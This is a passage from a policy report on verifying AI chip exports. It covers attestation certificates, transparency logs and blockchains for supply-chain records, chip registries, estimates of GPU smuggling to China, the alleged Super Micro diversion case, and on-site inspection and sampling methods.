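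Trusting the maker involves more than trusting its honesty. Bellemare lists six assumptions behind today's secure processors, including that the maker doesn't know the chip's attestation keys and that someone with physical access can't extract its root secret cheaply. Open designs such as Caliptra make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes in how a chip handles its keys, but someone must still certify each chip, usually the maker.

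Another remedy is to let several organisations certify the same chip. A conference preview from CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification for this, presented by engineers from Google and AMD. The chip generates a new key pair and signs a certificate request that ties the new key to the chip's existing identity and current measurements. A data-centre operator or tenant can then issue its own certificate. The specification gives all vendors a common method, which for now uses SPDM's general extension mechanism. The engineers expect SPDM 1.5 to include it.

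If chips supported alternative attestation certificates, a regulator could inspect a GPU at a port, certify its key there, and rely on that certificate in later checks. Not all NVIDIA hardware allows this yet. NVIDIA states that these certificates "are not supported" in documentation, updated in March 2026, for external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that protect some of its equipment.

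A simpler option with existing chips is for a regulator to record each GPU's public key during an inspection. Nobody could then use the maker's root key to add an imaginary GPU to the list. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the public keys of individual devices in this way, rather than trusting everything a manufacturer endorses. Neither approach helps if the GPU's hardware secretly leaks its private key, because the regulator would then be vouching for a key that someone else also holds.

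A maker could secretly sign a special firmware version for one customer and give the reference values only to that customer's checker. If checkers accept only firmware that appears in a public log, where nobody can delete or change old entries, the maker has to list the special version where everyone can see it.

Such a log usually combines its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Anyone who knows the final hash can confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. For a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. The CHIPS Alliance programme includes a proposal by engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense to log firmware packages for server management controllers and link the entries to attestation. The proposal doesn't cover GPU firmware.

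Someone would still have to examine the logged firmware to find a backdoor, which is difficult if the maker publishes only a hash or machine code. A log of chip certificates could be easier to use. If a maker had certified 1,010,000 GPUs but reported making only 1,000,000, an auditor could ask about the other 10,000 without understanding any code.

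## How is each change of ownership recorded, and does a blockchain help?

A public log of certificates could show how many GPUs a maker has certified, but not who has bought them since. An investigator has to collect sales and shipping records from several firms to find that out.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Seller | Buyer, price and quantity | The final user, if the buyer is a reseller |
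| Certificate of conformance | Manufacturer or distributor | Part number, often a lot or date code, and a statement that the parts meet their specification | Who held the parts on the way |
| Bill of lading | Carrier | Sender, recipient, and the number and weight of the boxes | Any check of what is in the boxes |
| Export filing | Exporter or its shipping agent | Type and value of the goods, recipient, and any licence | Serial numbers, and any later resale |

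If a server maker sells 64 accelerators to a distributor, and the distributor sells half of them to a reseller abroad, the papers for the two sales may not share any serial numbers. An investigator then has to match the sales by date and quantity, and may be unable to trace the accelerators further if the reseller has closed. Export filings could include serial numbers, just as US exporters of used cars already have to give each vehicle's identification number.

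Documents can also be false. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* lists forged documentation, such as a fake safety certificate, as a separate type of counterfeiting, and smugglers forge paperwork too.

### Counterfeit parts in defence equipment

Section 818 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2012 made defence contractors responsible for keeping counterfeit electronic parts out of what they supply. Under the contract clauses that followed, they should buy from the original manufacturer or its authorised dealers where possible, and they need a way to track parts from the manufacturer to delivery. If they can't trace a part, they have to inspect, test and authenticate it themselves.

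Electrical testing is a poor substitute for a good record because suspected counterfeits often pass. ERAI collects reports of suspect electronic parts. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed electrical tests and only 12% had failed, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. The share that would pass is probably higher, because firms often leave successful tests out of their reports.

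ERAI received reports of 748 parts in 2025, about 69% of them suspected counterfeits and the rest merely faulty. That is 29.1% fewer than in 2024, but the 2024 total included a batch of 248 parts reported by the US government. Without that batch, the fall is 7.4%. The 2025 total is close to the 768 and 786 that ERAI recorded in 2022 and 2023. Akhoundov suggests that reports didn't rise with chip sales partly because AI components, which drove much of the sales growth, are harder to counterfeit.

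These figures are a poor measure of how common counterfeits are, because they depend on who chooses to report. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of the 2025 reports, and original component manufacturers only 4%. Manufacturers can sometimes spot a problem that nobody else could. Omnetics, a connector maker, learned for example that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made.

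### The federal ban on certain Chinese-made chips

A newer law calls for suppliers to find out who made the chips in their products. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 bars US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips traceable to certain Chinese companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) lists these companies as the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the detailed rule in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Comments closed in April 2026, and no final rule seems to have followed.

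Under the proposal, a supplier would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before bidding. It could search manufacturers' websites and a government list of barred companies, and if these didn't give a clear answer, it would have to ask its own suppliers. It would then certify that its products contain none of the barred chips, or disclose what it had found so that the agency could consider a waiver. For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing barred chips. For example, an agency might be unable to buy a ground station for drones because of a chip in the drone.

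The main contractor would have to put the same terms into its subcontracts for electronics. Any contractor that discovered or suspected a barred chip after winning the contract would have to report it within 72 hours, although the law allows up to 60 days. To encourage reporting, the law protects a firm from civil liability if another company made the product. A firm that made or assembled the product itself is protected only if it makes a documented effort to find and remove the chips.

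Several exceptions apply. Agencies can keep their existing equipment and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The FAR Council estimates that the rule would cost the public and the government $530 million in its first year and $1.86 billion over ten years.

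Most of this tracing relies on firms accepting one another's attestations. A contractor with no reason to doubt a supplier's certification could accept it without further inquiry. This is probably good enough to find barred chips that suppliers have used unknowingly. It also helps that a chip's maker never changes and that most suppliers want to keep their government contracts. An export officer has a harder job, because a chip's owner can change with every sale and the latest owner may have the strongest reason to lie.

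### Following linked records back to the factory

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed a way to connect the records of different firms without merging their databases. *Supply Chain Traceability* (2025), a draft of the framework, defines five types of record, one each for when a firm makes a product, assembles it from parts, ships it, receives it or puts it to use (which NIST calls "employ"). Each record gives the time, the organisation and a unique identifier for the item.

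Records also contain links to the ones before them. As NIST (2024) explains in a presentation, a link consists of the address of the database that holds the earlier record, the search terms needed to find it, and the earlier record's hash. Suppose a data-centre operator receives a server and wants to check the history of accelerator 4471 inside it. The operator would do the following:

1. Take the link in its own "receive" record and fetch the server maker's "ship" record.
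2. Hash that record and compare the result with the hash in the link. A difference means that someone has changed the record since the link was made.
3. Follow the next link to the "assemble" record, which lists the accelerator among the server's parts, and continue until reaching the "make" record.
4. Read the ID from the accelerator and compare it with the ID in the "make" record.

The last step connects the records to the physical chip, and it is only as reliable as the chip's ID.

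*Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, September 2026), the final version of the framework, stresses that it needs no central repository. Each industry can run its own databases and share only what a buyer needs. But this depends on every database staying online and, as the draft acknowledges, on the honesty of the firms that write the records. The framework is voluntary, and there is little evidence so far of how well it works for chips. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* reported that its demonstration software was still under review. The closest working example in NIST's *Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability* is MediLedger, a system for pharmaceuticals.

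For export controls, the main difficulty is that each record links only to earlier ones. A buyer can trace an accelerator back to its factory, but an officer who starts from the factory's record has no link to the current owner. The officer would need an index of later records or have to ask each firm in turn who bought the chip. According to the draft, tracing forward raises more privacy problems, since it can reveal what identifiable people or businesses are doing.

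### How linked hashes expose an edit

The hashes in NIST's links can also protect a log that is kept in one place. The keeper computes each entry's hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

hₙ = H(record n, hₙ₋₁).

The example below has four records about accelerator 4471, with short, made-up hashes. Company Q sold the chip to R and later wants to hide the sale, so it persuades the keeper of the records to replace R with a more respectable buyer in record 2.

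| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. P ships 4471 to Q | a17c | a17c |
| 2. Q ships 4471 to R | 5e09 | c2d8 |
| 3. R ships 4471 to S | 81fb | 07a3 |
| 4. S installs 4471 at its data centre | d34e | 6b90 |

Records 3 and 4 still have the same text, but their hashes have changed because each hash depends on the one before it. Anyone who saved the final hash, d34e, can tell that someone has altered the history, even if they never saw record 2.

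If nobody outside has saved a hash, the log's keeper can edit an entry, recalculate the hashes and present a log that looks consistent. Giving the latest hash to people the keeper doesn't control makes such edits detectable. The keeper needs to do this often, because entries added since the last shared hash can still be changed unnoticed.

### Public logs of signed statements

The internet standards body IETF has turned this idea into SCITT, a general design for supply chains. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare it to notarisation. A firm signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. A buyer who has the service's public key can check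 the receipt offline.

The IETF requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries in the log, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. Without the second requirement, a dishonest service could show an export officer that S owns accelerator 4471 while showing a buyer that R still owns it. Auditors can replay the log to check that the service has followed its rules. Firms correct mistakes by adding a new statement, so the old one stays visible.

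The standard's examples concern software, though the design would also work for hardware. It doesn't prevent a firm from signing a false statement, and different firms can register statements that contradict each other. But a firm can't later deny or quietly withdraw what it signed. This helps an investigator who already suspects something, though someone still has to notice the contradiction.

### A blockchain for chiplets

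Both of these designs need somebody to run the log. A blockchain is a hash-linked log that several organisations keep together, each with its own copy, under rules for agreeing on the next entry. Valapu and colleagues propose using blockchains for chips built from chiplets, which are small dies combined in one package. The chiplets may come from countries whose firms don't trust each other, so in this proposal each group of firms runs its own blockchain, and links between the blockchains let a chip's history pass from one to another.

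Only manufacturers can register a new type of device and add individual devices to the log. Manufacturers and distributors can then start a transfer by listing the hashed IDs of the chips they are sending, and the recipient completes it by confirming the delivery. End users don't have to take part, so the record may leave out the final sale, to the buyer an export officer most wants to identify.

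The proposal's main addition is a reputation score. Firms with high scores should find it easier to sell, which is meant to give them a reason to join. When a finished chip passes the final buyer's inspection, each seller in the chip's history gains points equal to the price it charged. If the buyer reports a defective or counterfeit chip and a trusted authority agrees, the manufacturer loses a fixed percentage of its score. Later sellers can receive smaller penalties, but a firm that brings in chips from an untrusted group receives the full penalty.

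A simplified calculation shows how the score behaves. If every sale earns one point, a share p of the chips is defective, and each defective chip costs the seller a fraction c of its score, then the score levels off at about

1/(p × c).

A seller with 0.1% defects and a 1% penalty would level off at around 100,000 points. If it became dishonest and its defect rate doubled, its score would fall gradually towards 50,000. This fits a simulation in which sellers behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then badly for another 500,000. They ended with roughly the same score as sellers that had behaved badly throughout. However, the score takes tens of thousands of sales to adjust, and a smuggler may need to make only a few.

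Valapu and colleagues built a working version on four simulated computers and tested the scoring on a million simulated transactions among 1,700 imaginary firms. Trusted groups had better scores than untrusted ones, but partly because the rules punish sellers in untrusted groups more harshly. The researchers knew of no real data to test the scoring on. They also left wash trading unsolved, in which firms sell to each other repeatedly to raise their scores.

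The score could reward the smuggling that export controls are meant to prevent. A smuggled accelerator is usually genuine, so it would pass inspection and earn points for every reseller on the smuggling route. Expensive AI chips would earn the most because points depend on price.

### When a blockchain is worth having

The three kinds of record differ mainly in what a dishonest keeper can do.

| Problem | Signed database with one keeper | Transparency log | Blockchain |
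|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper deletes an old entry | Others may not notice | Anyone with a receipt can prove it | Several keepers would have to collude |
| The keeper refuses a new entry | The firm can only complain | The firm can use another log | Other keepers can add the entry |
| An owner sells one chip to two buyers | The keeper can block the second sale | Both sales are visible, but the log may accept them | The software can block the second sale |

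If each firm signs its own records, even the keeper of an ordinary database can't forge them. The keeper could still hide or delete records, but publishing regular hashes would expose most deletions. A blockchain's extra protection therefore matters when the participants can't agree on a keeper, as rival companies or governments might not. BIS is the obvious keeper for a US registry used to enforce US export controls. A database with signed entries and published hashes would do nearly everything a blockchain could, and would be simpler to run and correct.

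A blockchain still has the weaknesses of any signed record: a foundry can leave dies out, someone can swap the chip, and a seller can collude with a front company. Collusion would at least leave an investigator with two signed statements as evidence.

### Sharing a record without giving away the business

Firms have good reasons to keep sales records private, since these reveal prices, customers and production volumes. The IETF lets a firm register the hash of a sensitive document and keep the document itself. If the firm hashes each field separately, it can later prove a single fact without revealing the rest. Suppose a distributor's record contains the chip's ID, the buyer, the destination and the price. The distributor adds a different random number to each field, hashes the four results and signs the list of hashes. It can later give an export officer the destination and its random number,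 and the officer can check them against the signed list without learning the price. Without the random numbers, outsiders could work out a field by hashing every possible value, which would be easy for a list of countries.

This hides the content of the records but not their number. In the chiplet proposal, every member of a group can see how many hashed IDs there are, so competitors might be able to estimate a manufacturer's output. A private database that publishes only one combined hash would reveal much less.

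### Designing a registry for AI chips

A chip registry is a database that links each chip's identifier to its current owner and declared site. It addresses the problem with NIST's backward links, because an officer can look up a chip's ID and see who is responsible for it now. A workable entry might contain:

| Field | Who supplies it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID and public key | Designer, from factory records | Matching the entry with the chip's signed reports |
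| Model | Designer | Finding out which export rules apply |
| Owner and ultimate parent company | Buyer, confirmed by the seller | Checking for restricted buyers |
| Export licence or exemption | Exporter | Checking the conditions of sale |
| Site | Owner | Planning inspections |
| Status, such as in stock, installed, in repair or scrapped | Owner or repairer | Explaining chips that don't respond |

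Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied the idea in 2024, thinks a US policy would probably combine registration at manufacture with reports of later transfers. Registration looks fairly easy because the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them.

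A requirement to report resales would be much harder to enforce, especially outside the United States. US arms-export rules are a precedent for making American companies report transfers, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies. The US government could try to extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, and cut off companies that didn't report. Allies would probably object to that much American surveillance of their companies.

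The seller should remain responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms the transfer, as in the chiplet proposal. Otherwise a seller could name a buyer that had never heard of the deal. The registry could also check the buyer before the chips move, which would catch known restricted companies but not a convincing front company. Leasing needs separate treatment because the owner stays the same while the chip moves to another company's building. Customers who rent computing time over the internet would not appear in the registry unless cloud companies had to report them.

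Operators could sell working chips off the record by reporting them as scrapped. An operator with 10,000 accelerators could do this with 300 a year, or 3%, without necessarily raising suspicion. To prevent this, the registry could require an approved recycler to read each chip's ID and destroy the die in front of a witness. The maker could also revoke the scrapped chip's certificate. If the chip later signed a report, the revoked certificate would expose the fraud, but a smuggler's customer might never request a report.

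An exemption for small owners would spare universities and small businesses some paperwork, but it would encourage people to split their orders. If owners with fewer than 100 accelerators didn't have to register, 50 shell companies could hold 4,950 between them. A threshold based on the chip's performance is harder to exploit, since every chip above it has an entry regardless of who buys it. The threshold would have to rise as chips improve, or the registry might fill up with old models that nobody wants to smuggle.

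Car registration works reasonably well because a new owner needs it to drive legally and police can read the number plate. An accelerator sits in a locked building, so a chip registry would need some other incentive, such as limiting warranty repairs to registered owners. US firearms records are closer to NIST's approach. There is no general national register, so investigators start with the manufacturer and ask each business in turn. The trail often ends at the first retail buyer because many private resales leave no record. For prescription medicines, US law requires a serial number on most packages and electronic records from each trading partner, but there is no central government database.

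The cost of a registry seems manageable. Even if it cost $147 million a year, the expected long-run cost of section 5949, that would be $74 to $98 for each of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that NVIDIA shipped in 2024, a tiny part of the price. The actual figure could be quite different, since section 5949 covers far more suppliers but doesn't involve site checks or tracking resales abroad. According to Convergence Analysis, BIS would need more money to enforce a registry, and the executive branch usually can't provide it without Congress.

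Privacy may be the bigger problem. A complete registry would show where the world's AI computing power is and which companies are expanding, so foreign spies would want to steal it. The keeper could encrypt the records of owners and sites, give officials access only to the cases they are working on, and log every search. Someone buying a used accelerator needs less information, so the registry could answer a query about one ID with only "clear to buy" or "don't buy", and limit the number of queries per person.

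## How do AI chips go missing after sale, and can inspections find them?

A registry may list accelerator 4471 at a data centre in Malaysia, but somebody has to check that the chip is there. Some owners have a strong reason to lie, because restricted chips can sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so NVIDIA's newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

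Indictments and press investigations point to a smaller total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing, and two cases make up almost 90% of them. One involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company (about 141,000), and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (about 111,000). Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China or been somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

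To get from the allegations to a total, Epoch AI has to guess how many of the chips really reached China and how much smuggling nobody has noticed. In simplified form,

total = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in smuggling allegations arrived, and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 564,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this method. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. In the simpler calculation above, those rates give totals of 1.4 million and 176,000. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it's hard to know whether chip smuggling resembles either.

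A second method starts from the market inside China. In 2024, reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips each, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000. The two methods should agree, since every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches someone in China. They do agree, but both ranges are so wide that agreement was likely anyway.

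Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its market estimate. None of them includes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

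### Comparing customs records

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia but much less reason when they arrive in China, where selling the chips isn't illegal. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes a shipment of this kind, in which customs officers found 72 AI servers declared as computer components.

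Legitimate trade can also produce a mismatch. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, China might record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records a sale to Singapore. Many servers contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI therefore says only that the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, the gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the documented cases could count some servers twice.

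C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. That is less than 1% of the gap in the customs records. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and a careful smuggler would avoid naming them. Its findings are therefore good evidence that these routes exist but weak evidence of the total.

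### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the full account, so most of what follows is allegation.

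According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers for hidden customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents named Company-1 as the final user. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China this way over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

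Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

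The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers so that auditors would have something to count. Super Micro audited one warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December. Before the December inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say that it succeeded.

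Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an updated indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors accuse Shao of using his companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

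Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, while Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. When Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in April, it treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers as separate cases, partly because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. The new charges raise the possibility that the cases overlap, in which case Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

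The alleged fraud exploited the weak connection between a server and its serial number. An inspector who compared the serial numbers on the stickers with Super Micro's sales records could have found that they matched while the chips were in China. A better registry wouldn't have solved this, because it would have contained the same numbers.

Electricity use might have been a better clue. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips. That many H100s would draw over 100 megawatts, while servers in boxes draw none. A buyer might explain a few months of storage by saying that its data centre was late, but an inspector could ask the power company when the data centre would be connected, and that answer is harder to forge than a lease.

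Ordinary customer checks stop some smugglers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers a separate alleged plot to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. NVIDIA said the buyers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. Such checks are less reliable when senior people at the seller are helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

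### Five ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the US government could introduce within about a year. Five involve searching for the chips or following their paperwork. A sixth, covered in the next section, estimates a chip's distance from how long it takes to reply.

| Check | What happens | Effectiveness | Access required | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | A reviewer follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive | Review time, much of which software could save |
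| Site visit | Inspectors go to the data centre and compare the chips with the records | High | Invasive | Travel and skilled staff |
| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch through permanently installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Secure cameras and their installation |
| Directed video walkthrough | The owner's staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time on both sides |
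| Random return request | The owner has to send a chosen chip to a US office at short notice | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff |

"High" means the check would be hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state. "Medium" means a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced buyer could do so alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not the results of tests.

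**Document tracing** mainly helps confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, an auditor may need another government's help to see its records. NVIDIA and the server makers generally aren't liable for later diversion unless they knew about it, but they aren't allowed to ignore warning signs. Tracing can also be misled by false documents, which were allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

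A site visit is harder to fake, but the "high" rating seems too generous for a visit that only checks labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identities of the people they meet, look for signs of moved labels, and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. Export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now, and most owners don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. Operators authorised under the Data Center Validated End User programme already have to keep one, and they report twice a year.

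The International Atomic Energy Agency uses **fixed cameras** in nuclear inspections and seals them in cases that reveal tampering. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and giving it a cryptographic key, so that an owner can't easily substitute an AI-generated video. A laser scanner could also detect movement around the racks. The agency's cameras aren't for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found only one commercial model that seemed suitable, but they couldn't confirm that it records its location or the time.

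**In a video walkthrough**, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to use a recorded or computer-generated video. But staff could still show replica servers on a live video. To expose the alleged Super Micro fraud, the auditor would have had to ask staff to switch the servers on.

**Random return requests** would spare inspectors most of their travel. BIS would pick a serial number from a registry, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office through an established courier. Staff would check it and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

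An owner with help in China might be able to get a smuggled chip back before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But someone would have to remove the chip from a working server and get it through customs twice, which would be difficult to do repeatedly.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the disruption to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so 59 return requests would add little work. An owner of 10,000 chips would normally replace 45 a year, so 59 requests would more than double the work.

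### Who would do the checking

BIS would struggle to carry out many of these checks itself, because it has a fairly small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully close the gap. They favour having BIS accredit private auditors, much as financial regulators rely on accounting firms, though no such system exists yet for chips.

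Private auditors could add a lot of capacity, but an auditor that depends on an exporter for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems, as the allegation about a "friendly" auditor illustrates. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself, collecting the fees centrally, and sending its own inspectors to recheck a few randomly chosen sites. An auditor that had certified a warehouse full of replicas would then risk losing its accreditation.

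### How many chips to check

Checking every chip at a large site would take a long time, but an inspector can check a random sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that 59 random checks all find a chip in its place is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as it has many more than 59 chips. If half the chips were missing, five checks would be enough for a 95% chance.

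A site can pass inspection even if some of its chips have been smuggled out. An owner missing just under 500 of 10,000 chips would have about a one in 20 chance of passing. Those chips would cost around $15 million at the average price in the Super Micro case, or about 0.6% of the $2.5 billion in the indictment.

The inspector also has to choose which chips to check, preferably after arriving. If the owner knows the selection in advance, it can keep those chips and sell the others. The inspector has to sample each owner's chips separately, because BIS needs to know who diverted chips, and a random check of chips around the world might only confirm that some are missing.

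A rough calculation suggests the staffing would be manageable. If BIS visited 500 sites a year, and each visit took two people three days, including travel, it would need 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time inspectors. Getting permission to enter sites in other countries may be harder.

### Replicas, and how to detect them

This arithmetic assumes that an inspector who checks a missing chip will notice that it's missing. If the owner has put a replica in its place, the inspector may be fooled, just as imaging can miss a Trojan, and the same formula applies. With 5% of the chips missing and a replica in place of each, the results are:

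| Chance of recognising a replica | Chance that 59 checks expose the fraud | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The figures in the middle rows are probably optimistic, because they are calculated as if each replica gave the inspector a separate chance to notice something wrong. If all the replicas look the same, an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. If the inspector has only a 10% chance of being able to recognise that type of replica, even thousands of checks would expose the fraud only about 10% of the time, even if every real chip had gone.

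Remote attestation can solve most of this problem, because a replica doesn't have the real chip's secret key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then asking a powered-on chip to prove its identity cryptographically. An inspection could work like this:

1. The inspector arrives with a list of the chips that should be on site and picks 59 at random.
2. Staff switch on the servers that contain them. The inspector disconnects each server from the network and connects a laptop. Otherwise a fake server could pass the inspector's questions to the real chip in China.
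3. Each chip signs a fresh attestation report, and the inspector verifies it and looks for the chip's unique ID on the list.

If each of the 59 chips has to sign, moving a sticker no longer helps the owner, and one real chip can't be used for two IDs. The chance of finding a gap returns to about 95%, unless the owner has extracted a key or hidden a radio link in the fake server. The same test would strengthen random returns, although each embassy would need equipment to power the chips.

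The test takes longer than reading labels, and boxed servers need power and cooling before they can be tested. Some older chips may not be able to sign anything. The owner might also claim that the chips that don't respond are broken, but the inspector can compare this claim with the 0.45% replacement rate. Even if every chip that failed in the past year were still waiting for repair, the chance of finding three or more broken chips in a sample of 59 would be only about one in 400.

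A successful test shows that the chips were there on the day of the visit, but the owner could still ship them to China the following week.

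## Can an installed chip prove where it is?

Software could check a chip every day rather than only at the next inspection. The attestation exchange described earlier already lets a remote checker confirm which chip signed a reply, but confirming the chip's location also requires a measurement that the owner can't easily fake.

### Satellite signals and network addresses

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. In the open it can be accurate to about three metres, but the signals are weak and often don't reach inside a data centre. They are also easy to fake, because ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who built equipment to do this for about $200. Another team used false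 signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it.

Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which are harder to forge. But even a genuine signal shows only where the antenna is. An owner could put the antenna on a roof in Malaysia and the chip in another country.

An internet (IP) address is weak evidence too because, as noted earlier, an owner can route traffic through another country.

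### Turning a delay into a distance

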